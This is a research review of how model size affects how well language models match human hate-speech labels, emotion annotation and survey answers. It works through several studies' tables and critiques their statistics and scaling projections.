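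Existing models could provide a simple first test. The model card hosted by Modular lists Tulu models built on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with similar stages of post-training. All three are dense. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they could test the most important result here. If the 405-billion-parameter model predicted disagreement over negative emotions about as well as the 70-billion one, DeepSeek's low scores would probably reflect something other than size.

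## Do larger models label hate speech more as people do?

Larger models usually agree with people's hate speech labels slightly more than smaller ones do. This holds for most comparisons within a model family, though in some families the smaller model agrees more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scoring models against one reference label per item, so it is little help in judging whether they can predict how people's labels split. For hate speech, Ni and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations between model size and performance on that task.

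### Cohen's kappa

Many of these studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two gave the same label, and pₑ is the share expected if each had labelled at random while keeping its own overall label frequencies. Suppose a person and a model each label 30 of 100 comments hateful and agree on 80 of the 100 labels. By chance, both would choose "hateful" 9 percent of the time and "not hateful" 49 percent of the time, so pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. A model that always answered "not hateful" would match the person on 70 comments, but its kappa would be 0.

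### Seventeen models on Bangla comments

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) make the strongest recent claim that model size doesn't help, in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Seventeen models chose one of six labels for each comment: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful.

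The prompt also gave the model one of 21 annotator identities. Eleven were positive, such as "female", "Muslim" or "journalist", and 10 were negative, such as "not female". The mismatch score is the percentage by which a model's answers differ between an identity and its opposite, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the identity would score 0.

The table shows ten of the models, with each score averaged over the 11 positive identities or the 11 contrasts.

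| Model | Parameters (billions) | F1 | Kappa | Mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 8 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 20 (guess) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 22.0 |
| Mixtral | 56 (as listed) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 3.5 |
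| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 70 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 200 (guess) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 8.1 |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that model size is a poor guide to quality. Their main example is Qwen 2.5 7B, which did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three measures. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also very sensitive to the identity, with a mismatch of 31 percent between "journalist" and "not journalist".

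But this comparison is a weak test of size. OpenAI has never published a parameter count for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 20 billion is a guess, and the model is more than a year older than Qwen 2.5. The benchmark gives approximate sizes for all eight of its proprietary models, and the size it lists for one of the open models may also be wrong. It lists Mixtral at 56 billion, apparently by multiplying eight experts by seven billion. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) gives 47 billion for Mixtral 8×7B.

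The two models with the highest average kappa both have 70 billion parameters. Across all 17 models, using the guessed sizes, kappa correlates at 0.43 with the logarithm of parameter count. Across the nine open models, the correlation is about 0.4. Neither is statistically significant, which would require 0.48 for 17 models and 0.67 for nine. The benchmark therefore supports a weak link between size and kappa and gives no sign of inverse scaling.

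Comparisons between related models mostly show the same pattern. The two DeepSeek R1 Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the same kind of material, score 0.44 at 8 billion parameters and 0.74 at 70 billion. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B score nearly the same, as do Mistral and Mixtral. The clearest drop is from 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.63 for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

A low mismatch score can also be misleading. Mistral and Mixtral have the two lowest average mismatch scores of the 17 models, but also almost the lowest kappas. Their mismatch scores are low because they make much the same mistakes whatever identity they are given.

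The reference labels are another weak point. Three graduate students labelled each comment by majority vote, which hides any disagreement among them. Hasan and colleagues also chose overlapping labels to make the task hard. Models did better when the researchers removed labels one at a time, and removing "offensive" helped most. The paper also reports some results inconsistently. For GPT-4o mini labelling as a politician, kappa is 0.421 in the text and 0.598 in the table.

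### How much the task design matters

A model's labels can change a great deal when the researcher changes the layout of the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech, under 12 task designs. The designs combined three choices:

- whether the model judged the two questions separately, or together with one or the other first
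- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

All 12 are reasonable ways to set up the job, and the definitions stayed the same throughout. The team ran each combination three times.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across the 84 combinations of model and design. The next table splits that variation into its sources. Each figure is a standard deviation in percentage points.

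| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 3,000 tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeating the same run | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Choice of model | 3.3 | 6.9 |

The design of the task affected labels for offensive language more than the choice of model did, but for hate speech the model mattered slightly more. Human annotators also respond to the design of a task, but less strongly. Across five versions of a labelling form, the standard deviation for people was 3.3 points on offensive language and 2.7 on hate speech. Across the six model designs that, like the human versions, did not ask for confidence, it was 4.6 and 5.1. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points, but raised the share that models labelled offensive by almost 3.

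Two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, are from the same family and generation, so comparing them is one of the clearest available tests of the effect of size.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa between repeated runs | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Mean kappa between task designs | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Mean kappa with the human majority label | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Tweets whose offensive-language label changed with the design | 76% | 23% |
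| Tweets whose hate-speech label changed with the design | 72% | 36% |

(The kappa between runs is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers.)

The larger model's labels were much closer to people's, partly because they were more stable. A model that labels the same tweet inconsistently can't closely match human labels. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labeled offensive by 20 percentage points for the small model, but only 5 for the large one. All runs used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might narrow the gap.

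The other models show no sign of a further gain. GPT-4o-mini's mean kappa with people was also 0.54, Llama 4's was 0.50, and Mistral Large 3's was 0.47, below Mistral Medium 3.5's 0.56. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 0.59. These models differ in developer or generation, so comparing them tells us little about the effect of size.

Researchers who use a larger model still need to test several designs. Llama 70B's kappa with people ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 and Llama 8B's from 0.14 to 0.54, so the small model's best result was higher than the large model's worst. Some of that spread comes from pooling the two kinds of label. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows a related problem in research that relies on model annotations. Researchers with a free choice of model and prompt could reach a wrong statistical conclusion in 96.3 percent of cases. Allowing only the top models reduced this to 66.5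 percent.

### Six pairs of small and large models

*When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) tested a small and a large model from each of six model families. The models labelled 521 messages from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, as hateful or not. Under the original labels, 227 were hateful.

The team then repeated the test with a prompt that labeled each claim in a message by whether it was a factual claim worth checking. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for hateful messages and the F1 for the rest.

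| Model line | Sizes (billions) | Message alone: smaller | Message alone: larger | With claim labels: smaller | With claim labels: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 and 22 | 0.677 | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.662 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 32 | 0.687 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.773 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 and 72 | 0.528 | 0.701 | 0.621 | 0.766 |
| Mixtral | 47 and 141 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.498 | 0.758 |
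| Command R | 7 and 104 | 0.655 | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.593 |

When the prompt contained only the message, the larger model did better in four of the six pairs. Ocampo and colleagues also give averages for small, medium and large models, but these groups contain different model families. The averages are 0.604, 0.712 and 0.520, which looks like an inverted U, and the drop at the end is misleading because two of the three families in the large group (Llama, Qwen and Command R) did badly. With claim labels added to the prompt, the same models averaged 0.583, 0.645 and 0.674 on the same messages, a steady rise.

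In the team's other task, the models decided whether each claim was worth fact-checking, which is also a matter of judgement. The larger model agreed more with a human expert in four of the six pairs when the prompt had no examples, and in three when it had one example for each label.

Alali and colleagues used the same model lines to judge counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against a hateful post. Five experts had rated the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether someone could post them unedited. The models either scored one reply at a time or chose the better of two.

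The larger model of a pair agreed more with the experts in 46 of 72 cases when the models compared replies to the same post, and in 59 of 72 when the replies answered different posts. Both differences were statistically significant, although the 72 cases come from only six pairs of models and are far from independent. When the models scored replies one at a time, the larger model agreed more in 32 cases and less in 20, which was not a significant difference. The remaining cases were mostly ties at zero, because many models gave every reply the same score.

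These gains started from a very low level. The best kappa for choosing between two replies was 0.245, and no model did better than chance at judging whether a reply was ready to post when both replies answered the same message. Mistral and Command R were again the exceptions, as their smaller models usually did better on replies to the same message.

The large models agreed much more with one another than with the experts. On the coherence of replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts. Its average agreement was 0.44 with small models, 0.48 with medium ones and 0.72 with large ones. Agreement between two large models is therefore poor evidence that either agrees with people.

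### Where a model draws the line

Some apparent effects of size may come from how readily a model labels text hateful. Command R 104B scored only 0.380 on the Stormfront messages, and its precision and recall suggest that it labelled about 95 percent of them hateful. Labelling at that rate would have scored very well on a dataset where nearly everything was hateful.

Models of similar size also differ in how closely their labels match people's. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ministral-8B often mislabeled 70 percent or more of the 365 posts that annotators from five countries had all called hateful, while Llama 3.1 8B did far better. On about 20,600 tweets, most of which annotators had called offensive but not hateful, Llama did especially badly and Ministral was closer to the human labels. The most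 likely explanation is that Llama labels posts as hateful more readily.

The prompt can also change what a model labels as hate speech. Yuan and colleagues prompted models with Myers-Briggs personality types. Qwen 2.5 7B labeled 63 percent of the tweets differently under ENFP than under ESFP, although the two types differ in only one of four traits.

Guard models, which developers train to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, allow a more controlled comparison. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports multilingual results for Qwen3Guard at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The model can run in a strict setting, which counts borderline content as harmful, or a loose one, which does not. The larger version had the higher F1 in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 2 to 6 points. Changing the setting could have a far larger effect. On one set of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scored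 46.2 in the loose setting and 81.9 in the strict one.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a smaller gain between its own two models, with macro-F1 rising from 90.9 at 0.8 billion parameters to 92.1 at 4 billion, mainly because the larger one missed fewer harmful prompts.

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones from other families. In *GLiGuard* (2026), the largest model tested, ShieldGemma-27B, did much worse than several smaller ones, and a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.4 points of the best. Training data may explain some of this. *TRACE* (2026) compares two guard models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. The one trained on 2.80 million examples consistently did better than the one trained on 1.19 million, though they came from different developers and may differ in other ways.

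### Labels that no annotator chose

A model can disagree with the majority of annotators and still agree with some of them. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) looks for model labels that none of an item's annotators chose, and calls them "ghost predictions". For example, if five people rate a comment's offensiveness as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the model rates it 5, the model's rating is a ghost prediction.

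They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Qwen 2.5 7B, and Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B. The four datasets covered hate speech, violence, offensiveness and whether a comment was acceptable.

The team used conformal prediction to measure how sure the models were. This method starts with items that have known human labels and records how badly each label fits the model's probabilities. In a simple version, the misfit is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so a label with a probability of 0.9 has a misfit of 0.1. The researcher can then check whether a new label's misfit is high or low compared with those of the known labels.

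The smaller models were more confident over all predictions, but the larger ones were more confident on ghost predictions. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models diverge more from people. Their counts mostly suggest the opposite, since the smaller models generally made more ghost predictions, with the hate-speech dataset as the main exception. The average confidence scores on ghost predictions also cover different items, because each model has its own set of ghost predictions.

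The team then compared each model with individual annotators in the offensiveness dataset, where about 32 people had rated each item. They summarised each annotator by the quartiles of the misfit scores for that person's labels, and each model by the quartiles of the scores for its ghost predictions. For each demographic group, they calculated the share of members who were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. If similarity were unrelated to demographics, every group's share would be about 25 percent.

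| Model | Most similar group | Least similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Men aged 18–30, Arab culture (29%) | Women aged 18–30, Indian cultural sphere (22%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Women aged 18–30, Indian cultural sphere (32%) | Men aged 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa (18%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Men aged 30–50, Indian cultural sphere (34%) | Men aged 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women aged 30–50, Oceania (35%) | Men aged 18–30, Latin America (20%) |

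Models' agreement with people on hate speech does not change consistently with size. The group that agreed least with the small Qwen model agreed most with the larger one. Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa agreed least with the small Llama model, but agreed with the larger one slightly more than expected by chance.

When Lai and colleagues summarised the models from the other three datasets instead, all four gave the same result. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar, at about 29 percent, and young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar, at about 22 percent. The team suggests that this comes from a bias in the text all these models learned from. But with 169 men in the Sub-Saharan group, chance alone would typically move its share by about 3 points. The smallest Llama and Qwen models also had identical shares for all ten groups on one dataset, so this measure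 may barely distinguish between models.

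## Does scale improve the simulation of survey answers?

Larger models usually predict a group's survey answers better than smaller ones, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on labelling. The gains vary by country and type of question, and they don't show that a larger model will predict how annotators split over a particular post.

### Eighty-five models with fixed training budgets

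Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 base models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. The models have the same design and were trained on the same collection of web text, so the comparison avoids the differences between developers that make most studies of size hard to interpret. Training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each level of compute, they found the best balance between model size and amount of text, then used these points to trace how error changes with compute.

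The tests covered three kinds of prediction:

- For opinions, the model saw a person's region, sex, generation, education, class, religiosity and type of settlement, followed by a question from the World Values Survey. The team compared its probabilities with the answers of real people who shared all seven traits. The error was the KL divergence.
- For behaviour, the team used Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. In a typical one, a participant chooses again and again among four options that pay different numbers of points, and the model predicts the next choice.
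- For forecasting, the team used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model saw a person's earlier answers, for instance about how often they phoned friends and relatives, and predicted the answer for 2019.

Error fell steadily with compute on all three, following a power law like the one that relates a model's error to its parameter count:

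log L = β log C + α

where L is the error, C is training compute, and α and β are constants. If β is −0.25, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.25, or 0.56. The fitted lines accounted for 97 percent of the variation in error on behaviour, 88 percent on forecasting and 85 percent on opinions (r² of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.85).

These fits are very close, but r² measures how tightly the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Each line is also fitted to one point per budget, not to 85 separate models.

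Models this small are of little practical use, so the team also tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The team combined each model's results on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and programming into one score for general capability. They then measured how much of the variation in survey error this score explained.

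### Differences between countries

General capability explained 60 percent of the variation in error for Canada, but only 8 percent for Myanmar and 6 percent for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues attribute this difference to the training text. They counted mentions of ten large cities per region in a one-billion-token sample of their web collection, and found 27,107 for Canada and 761 for Myanmar. General capability explained more of the variation for regions whose cities were mentioned more often (Pearson correlation 0.7, rank correlation 0.8).

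The count covers only 8 of the 17 regions in the survey data. With so few points, the Pearson correlation is borderline significant, though the evidence for the rank correlation is a little stronger. Pakistan fits the pattern poorly. Its cities appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's and almost as often as South Korea's, yet general capability explained less for Pakistan than for any other region.

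Ziems and colleagues conclude that simulations of under-represented populations will improve more slowly. That may be right, but a low percentage here means that a model's benchmark results are a poor guide to its error on that country, not that scale fails to help. In the controlled series, where every model was trained on the same text, error for Myanmar fell with compute along a line with an r² of 0.9, a slightly closer fit than for opinions overall. The differences among existing open models must depend mostly on something other than compute, perhaps on how much text about the country each developer included.

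The kind of capability matters too. For Canada, survey error correlated most strongly with scores on tests of common sense (−0.73 and −0.78, meaning that models that scored higher made smaller errors). The correlation with programming scores was much weaker, at −0.38.

### Experiments and forecasts that improve slowly

Ziems and colleagues estimate that scale alone is unlikely to help with at least a third of the psychology experiments. To check whether the models just needed further training on examples of the task, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion) on Psych-101. They then looked at five experiments on which scale had helped least.

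In four of the five experiments, the largest model was not significantly better than the smallest in either family. One of the four measured risk aversion in choices between gambles. The others involved learning: choosing among options with linked rewards, taking up a new task without forgetting an old one, and carrying lessons over between related tasks. Results improved with size in the fifth experiment, which was about how patience relates to exploring new options. They also improved with size in two comparison experiments after the same training, so the training seems to have worked.

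A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect, especially with three or four sizes per family and 520 test transcripts spread over the whole collection. The finding on risk aversion is also narrow, since across the open models, general capability explained 12 percent of the variation in error on this experiment but 46 percent on another large study of risky choices.

Forecasting improves with compute, but perhaps too slowly to be useful. The best open model, Yi 1.5 with 34 billion parameters, predicted 65 percent of the 2019 answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five points would take over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. They appear to get that ceiling by extending a straight line between error and accuracy to zero error. But a model with zero error would give every correct answer a probability of 100 percent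 and always be right, so the line must bend before then and 77 percent isn't a real limit.

It is also unclear how much of the 65 percent reflects forecasting, because many people give the same answer in successive interviews and the paper does not report how well a program would do by repeating each person's last answer.

### Could the error for Myanmar fall to zero?

The paper's most optimistic projection is for Myanmar, where the lowest average KL divergence of any open model was 0.48, compared with 0.23 for India. Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. Their fitted line has a slope of −0.25, which means the error falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. They divide 0.48 by 0.25 to get 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

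This calculation subtracts 0.25 from the error for every tenfold increase in compute, but the paper's scaling-law formula multiplies the error instead. The table shows how much the results differ, starting from an error of 0.48.

| Increase in compute | Subtracting 0.25 per tenfold increase | Power law with β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |
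| 10,000 times | −0.52 | 0.05 |

KL divergence can't be negative, so the straight line must stop holding soon after the projection ends. Under the power law, 83 times the compute would cut the error by two-thirds, but no amount of compute would bring it to zero.

The projection also takes its slope from controlled models trained with at most 10^20 operations, but its starting point from the open models. One of these, Yi 1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations, or some 7,000 times more. If error had fallen by 0.25 per tenfold increase across that gap, the controlled models at 10^20 operations would have started from an error of at least 1.45. A program that gives equal probability to each of four options can never do worse than 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). So unless the open models improved much less per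 operation, either progress slowed beyond the fitted range or the line describes models that were still worse than assigning equal probabilities.

Even the 0.48 may be worse than the result of giving every answer equal probability. In the study that compared models' stated percentages with their token probabilities, people's answers to World Values Survey questions had an average entropy of 0.77, where 1 is an even spread. For a four-option question with that entropy, equal probabilities would give a KL divergence of 0.23 × ln 4, or 0.32. Answers in Myanmar may be more concentrated, which would raise this figure, but the paper doesn't report an equal-probability baseline.

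Finally, the target itself is noisy. The team kept a question for a group if at least 30 of its members had answered, and 30 people rarely reproduce the exact split of the population they come from. If n people answer a question with k options, a model that knew the population's true distribution would still have an expected error of roughly

(k − 1) / 2n

With 30 people, this error is 0.05 for four options and 0.15 for ten. No model, however large, can remove it. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, account for it by repeatedly drawing a third of the human respondents to estimate the best score anyone could expect.

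Ziems and colleagues warn that their projections are rough magnitudes, not precise forecasts. They also point to work that predicted a model's error to within 0.2 percent at 300 times the compute of the largest run used for the fit. Error for Myanmar will probably keep falling as models grow, but 83 is not a reliable estimate of the compute needed to eliminate it.

### Forty-five models on twenty datasets

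A broader benchmark also finds that larger models simulate people better, this time including the post-trained models that researchers mostly use. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, and tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The score compares a model with a program that gives every option the same probability:

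S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / equal-probability distance)

The distance is the share of answers that a prediction puts in the wrong place. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options. Equal probabilities misplace 20 percent of the answers. A model that predicts 50, 30, 15 and 5 misplaces 10 percent, so it scores 50. (In practice the team divides by the average equal-probability distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on questions that split people evenly.)

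The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The table lists the scores for four model families, from the smallest size to the largest.

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 8.8, 8.8, 11.9, 12.3, 13.3 | −12.0, 6.4, 20.8, 23.8, 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 4.1, 1.2, not tested | −0.2, 16.6, 28.4 |
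| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | −0.7, 7.7, 5.5 | −1.9, 18.6, 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13, 32 | 2.6, 13.8, 15.9 | −21.4, 9.6, 18.3 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of size adds about the same number of points. That fits the instruction-tuned Llama models well, which gained about 5 points per doubling throughout. It doesn't fit the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which gained 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters and then only 3 points per doubling up to 72 billion. Gemma gained nothing after 12 billion parameters.

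The base models gained less and reversed more often. Llama's drop from 4.1 to 1.2 may have come from lower precision, which the team used to save memory when storing the weights of the 70-billion-parameter base models. When they tried the same precision on the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, its average distance rose from 0.262 to 0.272, equivalent to about 3 points.

Letting models reason for longer had little effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from more reasoning effort.

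### Consensus and divided answers

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, sorting the questions by how much people's answers varied, measured as entropy. Where people mostly agreed, the instruction-tuned version scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank as answers became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better.

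Near-uniform answers would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that base models understand divided opinion. Most of the base models scored below 14, so on average their answers were not much closer to people's than equal probabilities would be. The comparison also mixes two methods. The team read token probabilities from the base models but had the instruction-tuned models state percentages, because token probabilities gave far worse results for the tuned models.

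The split at 0.8 could matter a great deal for annotation. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a minority of about 24 percent. In the annotation study by Ni and colleagues, every item in the high-disagreement subset had a larger minority than that, so all of them fall above 0.8, where instruction tuning hurt.

Simulating particular groups was harder than simulating a whole population. Naming a group in the prompt lowered the five best models' scores by 1 to 5 points on average, and scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they are. The team deliberately chose questions that groups answer differently, so typical losses are probably smaller.

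### Qwen 2.5 and opinion around the world

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to predict how people would answer 144 World Values Survey questions and compared the predictions with real answers from 66 countries and regions. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, and 1 is a perfect match. Among instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, scores rose with size except at 1.5 billion.

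The paper gives exact figures for China and Germany, and includes the 72-billion-parameter model. In the rows marked "guided", the prompt named the country, was written in its language and contained five examples of real answers from people there.

| Target and prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, no country named | 0.719 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
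| China, guided | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.836 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| Germany, no country named | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.740 | 0.823 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| Germany, guided | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.781 | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.892 |

With guidance, scores rise with each increase in model size for both countries. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beats the 3-billion one on Germany, and the 14-billion one narrowly beats the largest. Scores without guidance measure something slightly different. The model isn't told which country it will be compared with, so they show how closely its default answers happen to resemble that country's.

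Most of the gain again comes at the smaller sizes. From 14 to 72 billion parameters, a fivefold increase, the guided scores rise by only 0.01 to 0.02. The smallest models also score very low. Giving every answer equal probability, without reading the question, can score above 0.8 on this kind of measure, so part of the gain may only bring the models up to that level.

Liu and colleagues note that their result differs from that of an earlier paper by Liu and Chu, which they cite as finding no direct link between alignment and model size. The earlier paper was about whether models share people's values on social biases. The two findings may not conflict, because judging whether something is biased is closer to annotation than reporting a country's views on family or democracy is.

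### Votes and attitudes

A larger model can predict individuals' answers better but the overall distribution of answers worse. Ahnert and colleagues gave post-trained models descriptions of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answer, then added up the predictions for groups such as women or people in their thirties. The next table shows the change in the groups' average distance from the real answers between a smaller model and a larger one. Negative numbers mean the larger model was closer. The last column uses a different distance measure.

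| Models compared | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US attitudes, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | −0.047 | −0.089 | −0.133 | +0.017 |
| OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | −0.004 | −0.137 | −0.185 | +0.005 |
| Qwen 3, 8B to 32B | −0.102 | −0.132 | −0.118 | −0.016 |

The larger model was closer on every election. On seven questions about attitudes to social and cultural change, the larger Llama and OLMo models matched the groups less well than the smaller ones, but they predicted individuals' answers slightly better. Huang and Lee found a similar conflict when they changed the prompt instead of the model.

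The attitude data covers only 500 people, and the difference for OLMo is tiny. The figures also average over eight ways of getting an answer from a model, and on the German elections the choice of method mattered more than model size. Compared with reading the first token's probabilities, asking the model for percentages reduced the distance by 0.22 for the 2017 election and 0.30 for the 2025 election.

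### Why the effect is weaker in annotation

The strongest survey results come from base models, whereas people mostly use post-trained models as annotators. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares matched pairs of the two on survey opinions and finds that they have different strengths. In one of its tests, models answer freely, as if in an interview, and a second model sorts the answers into the survey's options. Post-training tends to narrow a model's answers, which would hurt it most on disputed items. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in SimBench the instruction-tuned models gained more from size than the base models did. Perhaps they gained mainly on questions with a consensus, which would fit the finding that size makes almost no difference on the most disputed posts. This is a guess, because SimBench doesn't break down the effect of size by how divided people were.

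Surveys and annotation also differ in what the model has to predict. A survey question asks about a topic that people have often discussed in public, so a model can draw on what it has read about Canadians or Democrats. An annotation item is usually a text the model has never seen, and the model has to work out who would object to it and why. Larger models store more knowledge, so scale should help more with surveys than with annotation. Consistent with this, SimBench scores across eight models correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics.

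SimBench only partly supports this explanation, however. It includes two labelling datasets, one on whether one statement follows from another and one on the safety of chatbot conversations. After controlling for the model and for how much people disagreed, predictions on these were about as accurate as on surveys from Europe and Latin America. Ratings of jokes were much harder to predict, and even the best models often did worse on them than if they had given every answer the same probability. The difficulty may therefore depend more on the kind of judgement than on whether the task is a survey or an annotation.

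The distinction between compute and parameter count probably matters most. In the controlled series from Ziems and colleagues, the amount of training text grows with the model, so the trend shows their combined effect rather than the effect of parameters alone. In the annotation study, other differences between the models could hide a modest benefit of scale.

The two studies also cover different ranges of training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model reaches 10^20 operations after about 2 billion tokens, and developers now train such models on trillions. The smallest model in the annotation study therefore used far more compute than any model in the controlled series. If most of the improvement comes early, as it did for Qwen 2.5, a study that starts at 8 billion parameters will miss much of it. The 85 controlled models are public, so researchers could run them on hate speech or emotion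 datasets to see whether predictions of disagreement improve over the same range.

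## Why might a larger model match people less well?

Larger models match people at least as well as smaller ones in most comparisons, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's low scores on negative emotions. Three explanations seem plausible. A larger model may stick more closely to its default reading of a text, whatever examples the prompt contains. It may express firmer political positions, which could affect its labels. Or its answers may concentrate on a single option, which would hide how divided people are. The evidence for all three is mostly indirect, because it shows that some larger models differ from smaller ones in these ways, but rarely that the difference makes their labels worse.

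### Measuring prior pull

Prior pull is a model's tendency to keep its labels close to its default reading of a text despite the examples in the prompt. It resembles the "strong prior" behind some of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' prior knowledge influences their emotion labels. They used 886 tweets from the SemEval 2018 competition, with 11 possible emotions, and 800 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, with the emotions grouped into seven. A post could have several emotions or none.

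Each prompt contained 5, 15 or 25 solved examples. In one run, the examples had their correct labels. In another, the team drew the labels at random from the dataset, so the prompt showed what the task was but not which texts go with which emotions. The model's answers in this run stand in for its default reading. Prior pull is then

pull = S(answers, default answers) − S(answers, true labels)

where "answers" are the model's labels after correct examples and S is a measure of similarity. One such measure, the Jaccard score, divides the number of labels that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Suppose annotators gave a tweet the labels anger and disgust. After correct examples the model answers anger and sadness, and after random ones it answers anger, sadness and fear. Its similarity to the true labels is 1/3 and its similarity to its default is 2/3, so the pull is 1/3.

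The pull toward default answers was stronger for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters than for the 13-billion version, and very strong for GPT-3.5. Only smaller models ever had a negative pull, meaning their answers were closer to the true labels than to their defaults. Correct examples barely improved GPT-3.5's score over random ones, and adding more examples didn't generally weaken the pull. But GPT-3.5's score almost doubled when the team labelled the examples with its own default answers and scored it against those, so the model could apply a labelling scheme consistently if the scheme matched its defaults.

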